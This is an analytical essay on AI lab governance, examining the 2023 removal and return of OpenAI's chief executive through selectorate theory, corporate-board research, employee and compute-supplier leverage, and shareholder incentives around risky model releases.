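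Murati became interim chief executive. That weekend, the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic, which could have put Dario Amodei in charge of OpenAI, according to The Information. Sutskever did not know which side had suggested it. He remembered a call in which Anthropic's leaders were excited but raised practical obstacles, and he said the talks ended very quickly. He was unhappy about the idea, but recalled that the other directors were much more open to it, Toner most of all.

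On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Hours later, Microsoft announced it was hiring Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research group. According to Fortune (2023), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then guaranteed a job to anyone who wanted to leave OpenAI.

On Monday, employees published a letter saying they might leave for Microsoft unless the whole board resigned and brought Altman and Brockman back. More than 750 people eventually signed, according to automated-website.pages.dev's *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*. Some counts at the time were slightly lower, but OpenAI had only about 770 employees, so nearly everyone signed. Sutskever was among them. Murati's name came first, although she had supplied much of the evidence against Altman, according to 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？*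 (2026), which is based on the journalist Karen Hao's book about OpenAI.

The directors gave way on Tuesday night, and Altman returned as chief executive. The new board had three members: Bret Taylor, a software executive, who became its chair; Larry Summers, the former Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo. Altman did not regain his board seat until March 2024. Microsoft received a non-voting seat, which it gave up a few months later.

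Summers and Taylor hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. The firm concluded that the old board had been entitled to dismiss Altman, but that his conduct had not made it necessary. It attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. OpenAI has never published the full report. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt the independence of Summers and Taylor, although both had gained their seats through the deal that brought Altman back.

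The trial testimony gives safety a larger role in the dismissal. Sutskever told the jury that Altman's behavior was bad for maintaining a safe environment for AI development. Both accounts can be right, because directors who can't rely on what the chief executive tells them can't judge whether the company is being careful. But the board did not dismiss Altman over one particular safety decision, so the episode is better evidence of whether a board can remove a lab's leader than of whether a bad safety decision would lead it to try.

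### Board size or board membership

Suppose that dismissing Altman took a majority of all the directors, counting Altman himself. On a board of six, that meant four votes, so he needed three supporters, including himself, to keep his job. With Brockman's support, he needed only one of the other four directors. On the earlier board of nine, dismissal would have taken five votes, so he would have needed five supporters, three of them besides himself and Brockman.

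Altman therefore lost his job on the board where he had to please fewer people. In selectorate theory, a smaller coalition generally makes a leader safer, so the smaller board should have helped him. If every director except Altman and Brockman had decided by tossing a coin, all four on the board of six would have turned against him about 6 percent of the time. On the board of nine, at least five of the other seven would have done so about 23 percent of the time, because the two loyal votes made up a smaller share of the board.

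Directors don't vote at random, and the departures changed the board's makeup as well as its size. Sutskever's testimony implies that a majority of the board was friendly to Altman before the departures. If, for illustration, that majority was five to four, any three departures would have left a board of six, but the balance on it would have depended heavily on which three directors left.

| Who leaves the board of nine | Friendly directors left | Opposed directors left | Could the board dismiss Altman? |
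|---|---|---|---|
| Three friendly directors | 2 | 4 | Yes |
| Two friendly, one opposed | 3 | 3 | No, the vote is tied |
| One friendly, two opposed | 4 | 2 | No |
| Three opposed directors | 5 | 1 | No |

The split is hypothetical, and nobody has testified about how Hoffman, Zilis or Hurd would have voted. But on these assumptions, Altman would have kept his job if even one of the three departures had come from the other side. The vote depended on who sat on the board, and the board's size mattered only because nobody had filled the empty seats. Three new directors friendly to Altman would have restored the majority Sutskever had been waiting to see disappear. One would not have been enough, because Altman's side would have held only three of seven seats and the other four directors could still have dismissed him.

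### Three votes that were not enough

Board votes explain Altman's removal but not his return. After he and Brockman lost their seats, the board had four members. When Sutskever changed his mind, the other three directors were still a majority. No shareholder could vote them out, so they could have kept refusing to reinstate Altman for as long as they liked.

One interpretation is that the directors who removed Altman were only the formal winning coalition, and that the real one, the engineers and Microsoft, restored him. The directors had the legal power to choose a chief executive, but whoever they chose needed engineers to build the models and Microsoft to supply computing power. Fortune's account supports this interpretation, because it attributes Altman's return to the threat of losing the staff and says that Nadella's job guarantee forced the board to give in.

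Nadella denied under oath that he had demanded Altman's return. He said Microsoft had asked the board for an explanation, tried to stabilize OpenAI, and prepared to hire Altman and other staff if necessary. Musk's lawyer called Nadella instrumental in reinstating Altman and choosing new directors. This disagreement matters less than it seems to, because once Microsoft had offered everyone a job, the employees' threat to leave was believable whether or not Nadella asked for anything.

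This argument can become circular, because it is easy to call the winners of any power struggle the real coalition afterwards. The idea is useful only if an observer could have identified those people beforehand. Sutskever could not, even though he had worked with the staff for eight years; he said he had not expected the employees to feel strongly either way.

The directors' votes also mattered. The letter had demanded that all of them resign, yet D'Angelo stayed. Altman had to accept an investigation and returned without a seat on the board. He would have had no reason to accept these terms if the directors' votes had not mattered.

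### What the directors could have done better

Another explanation is that the board had enough power but used it badly. Sutskever said the process had been rushed and the board was inexperienced. WilmerHale criticized the directors for acting quickly and for failing to warn the people most affected, investigate fully or give Altman a chance to respond. It also found that they had not expected their decision to destabilize the company.

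The evidence had weaknesses that a slower process might have fixed. Sutskever took several allegations from Murati without checking them with the people involved. One concerned whether a new model had gone through OpenAI's internal safety review, and Sutskever later realized he did not know whether it had. His memo suggested other people the directors could talk to, but he didn't know whether anyone had done so. He said he had since learned how important firsthand knowledge is in such matters.

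The board did more damage after the announcement by telling employees almost nothing about its reasons, while Altman and Brockman were reportedly phoning them with their own version. Many of the signers had probably never seen any of the evidence in Sutskever's memo. A detailed public explanation on the first day might have kept some of them from signing.

The directors had a reason for secrecy. Anyone they consulted might have warned Altman, who could then have rallied his supporters before the vote instead of after it. Microsoft had invested $10 billion in OpenAI that year and worked closely with him, and the senior staff saw him daily. The board's haste was partly a result of this structure, because a board in this position can either prepare quietly and surprise the people it depends on, or consult them and risk losing the chance to act.

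The board could have prepared fairly safely by writing a full explanation in advance and settling on a successor who wanted the job. Instead, in about three days, it appointed Murati as interim chief executive, considered a merger and then appointed Shear. According to the automated-website.pages.dev article, Murati was in contact with Altman about his possible return while privately supporting the decision to remove him. An interim leader in that position was unlikely to persuade the staff to accept the change.

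It is hard to know whether better preparation would have been enough. Microsoft's offer would probably have been just as attractive after a well-explained dismissal. But with more time and a credible successor, fewer people might have wanted to take it.

### Why the employees signed

OpenAI's employees had money at stake because the company had been arranging for them to sell shares to investors at a price that valued it at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value at the start of the year. Altman's removal put the sale in doubt, so on a cynical interpretation, the staff were protecting their payout.

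The number of people who signed the letter suggests that this explanation is incomplete. OpenAI had roughly doubled its staff in 2023, so hundreds of the signers were new and probably had few shares to sell. Microsoft also offered to match employees' pay, so they had less reason to fear for their salaries, although Microsoft could not easily have replaced the gains on their shares.

The few people who explained under oath why they signed cited the company's survival. Sutskever said he signed to keep OpenAI from being destroyed, and that he had not been worried about losing his shares. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety there, told the jury she signed because she feared the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. She thought Altman's return was the best way to keep OpenAI together.

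Two people's testimony can't establish why 750 people signed, and someone with a stake worth billions of dollars is unlikely to testify that he signed for the money. The motives also overlap, because the collapse Sutskever feared would have made the shares nearly worthless. But the accounts of Campbell and Sutskever, who had just voted to dismiss Altman, do show that people who signed did not always have confidence in him.

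Signing also required little sacrifice. The signers said only that they might resign, so nobody had to give up a job immediately, and the risk to each person fell as more colleagues signed. Once most of the staff had signed, anyone who had not would have stood out. The letter therefore shows how strongly the employees could threaten the board, but not how many would have left.

Campbell had helped to bring Altman back for the sake of safety, but this did not turn out as she had hoped, and she gained no influence over what he did next. She worried that the new directors lacked the safety experience of those they had replaced. By the end of 2024, OpenAI had disbanded both her team, which prepared for the risks of very advanced AI, and another that worked on keeping such systems under human control. Campbell left because she saw no other role there in which she could do the work she wanted.

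### When the company's value can walk out

The directors who dismissed Altman could not count on a successor taking over all of the company's resources, as a successor does in the corporate model. If most of the staff had left for Microsoft, Shear would have inherited an office, code and contracts, but hardly anyone to use them. Microsoft had plenty of computing power and a license to much of OpenAI's technology, so the employees could have continued similar work there.

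The earlier worked illustration can show how much this protects a leader. Suppose that a takeover would permanently leave the company with only a fraction s of its resources, R. A supporter's satisfaction in that illustration depends on the square root of what the leader spends. Both the rival's first windfall and everything the rival can offer later are therefore worth √s times as much as before. To match that offer, the present leader must spend

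m = s × k² × R

where k² is the share the leader would have to spend if nobody left. With four essential supporters and a pool of eight, that share was 54 percent. If a takeover would destroy nine tenths of the company, s is 0.1 and the share falls to 5.4 percent. The leader can do very little for the supporters and still be a better choice than a rival who would inherit a ruin.

This also shows why independence gave OpenAI's outside directors less protection than it might seem to. They held no shares in the company and would have lost little by giving up an unpaid seat. In the model, a leader would normally have to spend everything to keep such supporters loyal. But they still care about public goods, which for a nonprofit's directors include whatever the organization can do for its mission. If a change of leader would destroy nine tenths of that, the leader needs to spend only 10 percent.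 The staff could threaten the organization's ability to pursue its mission, which the directors were there to protect, so nobody had to bribe them.

Directors who will never accept the loss of the company can't resist people who are able to cause it, and Toner seems to have seen this. Sutskever recalled a meeting in which executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. He remembered Toner replying that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. Her answer shocked many employees, who quoted a similar remark in their letter. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he didn't think the company was in them.

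The directors did face some personal risk, since even a director without shares may fear a lawsuit. Toner said that a company lawyer had tried to intimidate her by warning that the directors could face legal claims if OpenAI fell apart (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members*).

OpenAI also lacked the endless supply of rivals that the model assumes, because few people would have taken over a company whose staff were threatening to leave. Each day without a convincing successor made the employees' threat more serious, which made the job less attractive.

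Another assumption had failed before the vote, because Toner could not be sure of keeping her seat. In October 2023 she had published an article that criticized OpenAI and praised Anthropic, and Sutskever and Altman discussed asking her to leave the board. Sutskever said he had supported the idea at least at one point. Zeilberger's work implies that a director who may lose her seat anyway risks less by turning against the leader. But Toner gave different reasons for her vote, and there is no evidence that she voted to protect her seat.

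### The power of employees today

Employees have used their leverage at least once since then, in a dispute about politics. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political fundraising group that lobbies against AI regulation. Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that staff questioned the company's links to the group at a tense meeting in May 2026. OpenAI publicly distanced itself from the group on June 1. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that by October, Brockman had told employees he had no plans to give another $25 million and had called the matter "so much of a distraction."

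The headline of *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) credits the staff with the change. If that is right, one of OpenAI's most senior leaders changed course under pressure from people who had no vote on his job. But the concession cost the company nothing, because the money was Brockman's. Delaying an important model would be far more expensive, and employees who hold shares would bear part of the cost.

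In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement about the danger that AI research could speed up beyond human control. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing AI development. About a third of the signers, 394, worked at OpenAI. The signers included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. The statement contained no threat to resign, so it shows that hundreds of OpenAI employees will publicly support a safety concern, but not that they would quit over it.

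Individual employees are much weaker. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, the three say that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI defended the firings by alleging a "breach of trust" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). The researchers dispute some claims about them, including that they were behind a leak to the press.

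Whoever is right, a lab can replace three researchers more easily than several hundred. Employees' power depends on acting together, which was unusually easy in 2023 because OpenAI was small, the dismissal was a single dramatic event, and one employer had offered to hire everybody. A questionable safety test or a slightly early release gives employees much less reason to act together, and many may not hear about it.

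A leader can also weaken this power in advance by removing the likely organizers one at a time. By contrast, *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes elite researchers leading a rebellion at their companies. These researchers are the hardest to replace and can easily find work at a competitor, so a lab has more reason to listen to them than to the same number of other employees.

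### Suppliers of computing power

Employees who leave a lab also need computing power, or they can't take much of the lab's value with them. Microsoft could offer OpenAI's staff both jobs and the computing power to continue their work, which made it far more influential than an investor who could supply only money. It was also OpenAI's main source of computing power at the time. OpenAI has since signed large contracts with several other suppliers, so Microsoft alone could do less damage to it today.

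Amazon and Google are in a similar position at Anthropic. Their shares carry almost no votes, but Anthropic trains and runs its models on chips from both companies, and they can refuse to supply more. If Anthropic's need for computing power doubled every year, and its suppliers honored every existing contract but refused to expand, after a year it would have half of what it needed.

Having more than one supplier reduces this risk. If Amazon and Google each provided half of Anthropic's computing power, Anthropic would keep half if it lost either one, and the remaining supplier would have a good reason to offer more. If they acted together, Anthropic could be in serious trouble, although competition between them makes this less likely.

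A supplier threatening to cut off a lab also has to consider what it would lose. Amazon or Google would lose sales by refusing Anthropic, and would probably reduce the value of its own Anthropic shares. Microsoft was in a better position in 2023, because employees who left OpenAI would have joined Microsoft. Such a threat would be most believable from a supplier that could hire the lab's staff, and Google fits best because it has a leading AI lab of its own.

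If the directors appointed by Anthropic's trust dismissed Dario Amodei, the other founders and much of the staff might follow him to another company with enough computers. Anthropic's directors could then face the same choice as OpenAI's, between taking him back and overseeing a much weaker company. The founders' unity could make an exodus easier to organize than it was at OpenAI, but some employees might stay because they would lose valuable shares by leaving.

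A lab's leader may also come to depend less on employees and more on suppliers. *Pacing the Frontier* says the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. A lab whose AI systems did most of its research would lose less if its researchers walked out, and more if its suppliers refused to provide the computers those systems run on.

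## Whether larger boards and wider ownership make removal more likely

The threat of a mass walkout brought Sam Altman back to OpenAI, but few boards that dismiss a chief executive face one. Removal usually depends on whether the directors will act, and research on hundreds of companies gives some idea of when they do. Political scientists have also tested selectorate theory on governments, which it was designed to explain. Most of the debate about those tests concerns what leaders provide, such as health care and schools, rather than how easily they lose their jobs.

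### Tests on governments

In *The Logic of Political Survival*, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues argued that leaders last longest when they depend on a small coalition drawn from a large selectorate. No government publishes the size of its coalition (W) or selectorate (S), so to test the theory across many countries, they built rough indexes from general features of each political system, with five possible values for W and three for S.

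W, the index of winning coalition size, rises and falls with ordinary measures of democracy. If large-coalition countries have better health care, the reason might be the size of the coalition or something else about democracies, such as a free press. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, showed that the tests in the original book, *The Logic of Political Survival*, had not separated the two explanations.

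A standard regression would include both W and democracy, and would attribute the variation they share to neither. *The Logic of Political Survival* instead replaced democracy with the part of it that W could not explain, which attributed all the shared variation to W. Clarke and Stone proved that the resulting estimate for W has the same bias as one from a regression that omits democracy.

Many results changed once Clarke and Stone corrected this. Moving from the smallest coalition to the largest was associated with a rise in government spending of 2.3 percent of GDP in the original test, but a fall of 4.5 percent in the corrected one. The book had also linked the largest coalitions with nearly 13.5 extra years of life expectancy, more than four times the corrected estimate. Of the 70 results they checked, 28 lost statistical significance and another five became significant in the opposite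 direction.

The theory's creators accepted the criticism of their method but not the critics' conclusion. *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, 2008) reports new tests that control for other elements of democracy without the faulty technique. Coalition size had the predicted effect on 28 of 31 public and private goods, and it explained more than those other elements did for 25 of the 31.

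Gallagher and Hanson (2013), in *Authoritarian Survival, Resilience, and the Selectorate Theory*, remained skeptical because they thought the measures of W and S were still poor. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *A new indicator of coalition size*, built a new index of W from V-Dem, a large database on countries' political institutions. The index generally performed better than eight standard indicators of regime type on 30 measures of what governments provide. This was also true among democracies alone and among non-democracies alone, so the index must do more than tell the two apart.

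The link between large coalitions and public goods has reasonable support, but there is much less evidence that a wide pool of possible supporters protects a leader. In the book's data, W and the ratio W/S are almost perfectly correlated (0.99), so tests on those data can hardly distinguish a leader whose supporters are easy to replace from one who has few supporters.

The evidence on how long leaders last has a similar weakness. According to the course notes *Selectorate theory*, the political scientist Ryan Kennedy examined in 2009 how leaders' survival relates to W, or W/S. *Winning Coalition Size and Economic Performance* (Hanson and Gallagher, 2012) cites Kennedy's work for the objection that the theory's key concepts are hard to measure. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* argues that flawed measures cast doubt even on the theory's central claims about leaders' survival.

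Cases of sick leaders test loyalty more directly. National leaders become more likely to lose power in a coup or revolt as they approach death from natural causes. This fits the theory, because a dying leader cannot go on rewarding supporters. Poor performance does not seem to be the reason, since economic growth improves under sick leaders. But these cases concern how long a leader can keep rewarding supporters, not how many people could replace each supporter.

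A different problem is that East Asian governments with small coalitions have followed very different policies. China's economic policy changed radically after 1978, but Hanson and Gallagher find no evidence linking this to a change in the measured size of its coalition or selectorate. Small elites ran both North and South Korea in the 1960s, yet the South grew rapidly for decades and the North eventually suffered famine. Hanson and Gallagher conclude that what coalition members want matters more than how many there are. A few countries are not enough to settle the question, but the vote to dismiss Altman at OpenAI also depended more on who sat on the board than on its size.

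### Counting supporters at 463 companies

In their 2004 paper on companies, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith set out the model and test the theory using data on 372 randomly chosen American public companies and 91 that faced allegations of securities fraud between 1989 and 2001. Their main analysis of fraud covers 1,395 company-years, each representing one company in one year. In 141 of these, an alleged fraud followed within two years.

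Companies do not report the size of their winning coalitions, so the study estimates W from three counts:

- The number of officers and directors, which averaged 12.5.
- The number of officers who received stock options that year, which averaged 2.6.
- The number of outside directors, who don't work for the company. This averaged 5.9, and for a given total of officers and directors, the study treats more outsiders as a sign of a smaller coalition.

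For S, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith used the number of shares and several measures of how much of the stock large owners held.

The study measures what companies paid out, how their market value changed and whether they later faced allegations of fraud, but not whether they dismissed their chief executives. The theory connects these three outcomes with the chief executive's job security, but each has other possible causes.

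Private rewards to directors and senior officers averaged about 4 percent of all benefits, and Bueno de Mesquita and Smith estimate that three more coalition members would reduce this to about 3 percent. They also estimate that a company with the extra members would be worth about 10 percent more at the end of the year, or about $1.1 billion instead of $1 billion.

Both estimates assume that the number of officers and directors and the number of officers with stock options each rise by three, as when a company appoints three officers and gives them all options. Adding three outside directors would raise only the first number. On the study's figures, private rewards would then fall from 4 percent to about 3.8 percent, a change too small to distinguish from chance, and market value would rise by about 5 percent. Reformers who want a larger board usually want more outside directors, so the smaller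 estimates are the relevant ones.

Company size may explain part of the result on private rewards. The study divides the cash and perks of directors and top officers by a total that consists mostly of the company's market value. Rewards of $4 million would be 4 percent of the total at a company with $96 million of market value and dividends, but only 0.4 percent at one with $996 million. Larger companies also tend to have more officers and directors, so private rewards would look smaller at companies with larger coalitions even if coalition size had no effect. The study controls for the number of shares, which is only a rough guide to company size. It also leaves stock options out of private rewards, although options may be the most valuable reward at a fast-growing AI lab.

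When Bueno de Mesquita and Smith compared each company only with itself in other years, a common way to deal with differences between companies, the effects of their governance measures weakened. They were not surprised, because they had an average of only 3.2 years of data per company and many coalitions hardly changed in that time. That explanation is fair, but the main results still rest on comparisons between companies that may differ in many other ways.

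### Fraud as a sign of an insecure job

A chief executive who could easily lose the job has more reason to hide bad results, so Bueno de Mesquita and Smith treat fraud as a sign that the job is insecure. The study's estimates imply the following changes in the odds of an alleged fraud within two years, if everything else about the company stays the same.

| Change at the company | Change in the odds of alleged fraud |
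|---|---|
| Three more officers, all with stock options | 63% higher |
| Three more outside directors | 25% lower |
| Twice as many shares | 61% higher |
| Ownership concentration rises from zero to a middling level | More than three times as high |
| Ownership concentration rises from zero to twice that level | About the same |

More officers with options went with more fraud, as the theory predicts if a larger coalition makes the chief executive less secure.

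Bueno de Mesquita and Smith take the result on outside directors to mean that outsiders are often not essential supporters, so a chief executive with a board full of them depends on fewer people and is more secure in the job. But outside directors might also reduce fraud by making it harder to get away with, which would make them a check on the chief executive. The fraud data fit both explanations, which have opposite implications for accountability.

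Companies with more shares had more alleged fraud, which contradicts the theory. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith use the number of shares to measure the selectorate, and they expect a larger selectorate to make chief executives safer and fraud rarer. They nevertheless describe their results as consistent with expectations for every variable. Perhaps large companies attract more attention from investigators, which could also explain some of the alleged fraud at companies with many officers.

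The findings on ownership concentration fit the theory better. Fraud was least common where ownership was either very scattered or very concentrated, which matches the prediction that chief executives are least secure when ownership is moderately concentrated.

However, the study's index of concentration combines managers' shares with those of institutions. A company whose managers own a third of the stock can score about the same as one where a single outside fund owns a third, although only the fund is likely to want the managers out. The study also measured the stake of the largest single owner and found a similar pattern, but it was not statistically significant.

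The model predicted fraud well when Bueno de Mesquita and Smith estimated it on data from before 1997 and applied it to later years. Of the 13 company-years with the highest predicted risk, 11 preceded an alleged fraud, compared with four of the 163 with the lowest. The energy company Enron received the highest risk rating in 1997, a year before the first fraud the study lists for it.

The 85 percent success rate in the riskiest group would be lower among companies in general, because the data include every known case of alleged fraud but only a sample of other companies. If only 1 percent of company-years preceded a fraud, and the model gave its highest rating to the same proportions of honest and fraudulent companies as before, only about 30 percent of those ratings would be correct.

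For later years, the model gave a fraudulent company-year a higher risk score than an honest one 88 percent of the time, but some of the same companies also appeared in the earlier data. When the researchers estimated the model on half of the companies and tested it on the other half, the figure averaged about 79 percent, still well above the 50 percent expected from guessing. But the model also uses dividends, pay and perks, so its accuracy does not show that the researchers measured W and S correctly, or that the theory is right about why people commit fraud.

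### When boards dismiss a failing chief executive

The economist Michael Weisbach estimated that only 6.1 percent of companies in the bottom tenth for stock returns changed their chief executive, according to Bueno de Mesquita and Smith. If a reform doubled that rate, about 88 percent of the chief executives at these companies would still keep their jobs. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith also cite research that suggests boards do act when performance is very bad.

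These low numbers may understate the threat of dismissal, since some chief executives work harder for fear of losing their jobs. Boards have also become tougher. Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach (2008), in *The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance*, cite evidence that dismissals became more likely between 1971 and 1994, and later evidence of the same trend.

Weisbach reported in 1988 that a chief executive's departure depended more on performance when outsiders dominated the board. This fits the loyalty argument, since outside directors usually have less to lose under a new chief executive. It fits less well with the 2004 study's assumption that more outside directors make a chief executive more secure.

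The research on board size is harder to reconcile with selectorate theory. In a 1996 study of 452 large American industrial companies, the economist David Yermack found that those with smaller boards were worth more relative to their assets. Their chief executives also faced a stronger threat of dismissal for poor performance. According to the theory, a chief executive who has to satisfy fewer directors should be safer.

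The boards of Hewlett-Packard and OpenAI both shrank before they dismissed their chief executives, as Yermack's finding would suggest. But both boards are well known because of those dismissals, so they are not a fair sample of boards that shrank.

### Why a larger board might do less

One explanation is that directors on a larger board leave the work to one another. Adams and colleagues use a simple model to show that this is possible but not inevitable. Suppose that N directors share equally in the benefits of their combined effort. Each director goes on working until the personal cost of a little more effort equals a 1/N share of the benefit. If that cost is e^γ for a director who already puts in effort e, the board's total effort is

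N × (1/N)^(1/γ)

The result depends on γ, which measures how steeply the burden of effort rises. If γ is 2, expanding the board from five directors to ten raises total effort by about 41 percent. If γ is 1, total effort stays the same, and if γ is one half, it falls by half. Nobody knows the value for real directors, so the model cannot show whether a larger board would watch a chief executive more closely.

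Many directors may not see removing the chief executive as their job. In a survey from the early 1990s that Adams and colleagues cite, 75 percent of directors said they set strategy and overall direction. Only 45 percent said they oversaw top management, and 26 percent mentioned hiring and firing the chief executive. Few of those surveyed were American, and boards have changed since then, but adding directors who don't see removal as their job would do little to increase the threat of dismissal.

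Another explanation is that board size does not cause the difference. Companies choose their own boards, which Adams and colleagues regard as a central problem for research on the subject. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a simple business does best with seven directors and earns a 12 percent return. A complicated business does best with 12, because it needs directors who know its different markets, and earns 9 percent. Comparing the two would suggest that the complicated business should shrink its board, but doing so might reduce its return to 7 percent.

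The same problem affects research on outside directors. A chief executive with excellent results can more easily ask for friendly directors, while investors may insist on independent ones after a bad year. Independent boards might then dismiss more people partly because they are more common at companies in trouble. Weisbach's comparison is less vulnerable to this problem than a simple count of dismissals, because it measures how strongly departures depend on performance. But companies that choose independent boards may also, for other reasons, be more willing to replace a failing leader.

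Adams and colleagues also warn against assuming that a company whose structure looks poor could easily improve it. Competition should push companies to fix obvious mistakes, so a structure that survives may be the best available response to a difficult situation. This argument is weaker for AI labs, because some of their structures are new and founders designed several of them to withstand pressure from investors.

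### Large owners

Evidence on ownership agrees better with selectorate theory. In 1997 the economists David Denis, Diane Denis and Atulya Sarin found that top executives were more likely to lose their jobs if the company had a large outside shareholder, and less likely if its officers and directors owned a lot of the stock, both of which Bueno de Mesquita and Smith expect.

The loyalty argument isn't needed to explain the first result, however, because large owners also have more to gain from paying for a campaign. Both explanations imply that spreading the same stock among more people makes dismissal less likely. Only the loyalty argument implies that directors would become more reluctant to rebel if a company kept its large outside owners but gained many qualified candidates for its board, and none of these studies tests that.

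Rules that protect managers from removal also seem to harm shareholders. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith cite several studies from the 1980s in which takeover defenses and supermajority requirements for replacing management reduced the value of companies. These results support making dismissal easier, but they offer little evidence about whether more people should take part in the decision.

### What each kind of broadening predicts

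The table compares what the theory and the research imply about dismissal for poor financial results.

| Change | What selectorate theory predicts | What research on companies suggests |
|---|---|---|
| A larger board | Dismissal becomes more likely if the leader needs more supporters | Yermack found a weaker threat of dismissal on larger boards |
| More outside directors on a board of the same size | Dismissal becomes more likely if they have less to lose, but less likely if they are not essential supporters | Weisbach found that departures depended more on performance |
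| Stock spread among more small owners | Dismissal becomes less likely | Denis and colleagues' results point the same way, since large outside owners made dismissal more likely |
| More stock in managers' hands | Dismissal eventually becomes less likely | Denis and colleagues found the same |

The evidence gives little reason to expect that a larger board or more shareholders would increase a chief executive's risk of removal. Replacing insiders with outside directors seems more likely to have that effect, as does having at least one large owner who is independent of management.

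How well these findings apply to an AI lab depends on its structure. Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft are large public companies like those in the research, although Alphabet's founders control its votes. Meta and Anthropic also have large outside investors, but these investors cannot outvote the people who control the companies. Adams and colleagues exclude nonprofit boards from their survey, partly because data on them are scarce, so its findings may not apply to the OpenAI Foundation.

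None of these studies measures safety decisions. They define poor performance by stock returns or profits, so a chief executive who raised the share price by releasing a dangerous product would count as a success. The outside directors Weisbach studied were quicker to remove chief executives who lost money, and might have been just as quick when the loss came from being careful.

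## Whether those who can remove the leader want safety

Outside directors who dismiss chief executives for losing money give their successors a reason to avoid losses. This makes a lab safer only if its unsafe decisions also lose money. In the corporate version of selectorate theory, even the public goods go only to shareholders. Most people whom an unsafe AI system could harm own no stock in the company that built it and have no vote on who runs it, so a chief executive can put them at risk without losing any supporters.

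### When a dangerous release pays

Suppose releasing a new model would earn a lab's shareholders $20 billion but carry a 2 percent chance of an accident that does $2 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $40 billion, so on average the release leaves the world $20 billion worse off. Whether shareholders want the release depends on how much of the damage they would bear.

| Share of the damage that shareholders bear | Their expected loss | Their expected result | Do they want the release? |
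|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $20 billion gain | Yes |
| 10% | $4 billion | $16 billion gain | Yes |
| 25% | $10 billion | $10 billion gain | Yes |
| 50% | $20 billion | No gain or loss | Indifferent |
| 75% | $30 billion | $10 billion loss | No |
| 100% | $40 billion | $20 billion loss | No |

If shareholders bore less than half of the damage, they would want the chief executive to release the model. A chief executive they could easily dismiss would find it hard to refuse, so more accountability to shareholders would increase the risk to everyone else.

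Shareholders can lose no more than the value of their stock, so they bear a smaller share of the damage from larger disasters. If a lab is worth $400 billion, its shareholders bear at most 20 percent of the damage from a $2 trillion accident and at most 2 percent from a $20 trillion one. Shareholder power is therefore least useful against the largest disasters. It works better against ordinary failures, such as a model deleting customers' files, because these cost the company sales.

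### Shareholders as members of the public

An accident could also harm shareholders personally. *Firm Ownership and Pollution* (Kwok, Spiro and van Benthem, 2025) models a company whose precautions benefit everyone equally but cost each owner in proportion to their shares. Small owners therefore want more precautions than large ones.

If a lab with 10 billion shares accepted a delay costing $10 billion, shareholders would lose $1 a share. Suppose the delay would also lower everyone's chance of dying in an AI accident by one in 50,000. Someone who values their own life at $10 million would pay up to $200 for that reduction. Out of self-interest, a person with 100 shares should support the delay, since they would lose only $100, while anyone with more than 200 shares should oppose it. A founder with 200 million shares would lose $200 million for the same $200 benefit, and would support the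 delay only out of concern for other people.

Kwok and colleagues prove that if all owners have equal stakes, a company with more owners takes more precautions. This is a new argument for spreading a lab's shares widely.

When owners hold different stakes and votes follow shares, the deciding owner is the one whose shares bring the running total to half, counting from the smallest owner up. In one of the paper's examples, six owners hold 7, 10, 15, 15, 20 and 33 percent, and the owner with 20 percent decides. If the largest owner gives 6 percentage points to the smallest, an owner with 15 percent decides and the company becomes more cautious. If the largest owner gives them to the owner with 20 percent instead, that owner still decides but, now holding 26 percent, wants less caution. Giving shares to people who had none never makes the company less cautious.

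Selectorate theory implies that spreading the shares makes a leader harder to remove, while this model implies that the people who could remove the leader would want more caution. The two effects work against each other, and neither model shows which is larger.

The second effect also depends on small owners casting their own votes. Many people own stock through funds, whose managers vote on their behalf. A manager who considers only the value of the fund would count the $1 a share that the delay costs and ignore the $200 that each client would pay for a safer life.

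### Investors who own a piece of everything

A fund manager who cares only about money might still oppose a dangerous release. Index funds hold stock in most large listed companies, so a release that harms other companies lowers the fund's value. *The Future of Disclosure* (Coffee 2021) states the optimistic view: "Owning the market, the 'universal' shareholder will protect the market." *Externalities and the Common Owner* (Condon 2021) uses this reasoning to explain why large investors have pressed fossil fuel producers to cut emissions substantially.

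The argument becomes more relevant to AI labs when they go public, because index funds automatically buy shares in large listed companies, as AUT's *What happens when AI giants go public?* explains.

In the earlier example, suppose that 60 percent of the expected damage, or $24 billion, would fall on other listed companies. A fund that owned 5 percent of the lab and 5 percent of everything else would gain $1 billion from the release and lose $1.2 billion on its other stock, so it should oppose the release. If it owned 7 percent of the lab, it would gain $1.4 billion and should support the release. It should also support the release if it owned 5 percent of the lab but only 30 percent of the damage fell on other listed companies. So fairly small differences in what a fund owns and who bears the damage can change whether a release is in its financial interest.

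*Controlling Externalities* (Dharmapala and Khanna, 2021) describes the theory as being about harm that companies do to each other. Deaths or the loss of political freedom would affect a fund only insofar as they reduced companies' profits.

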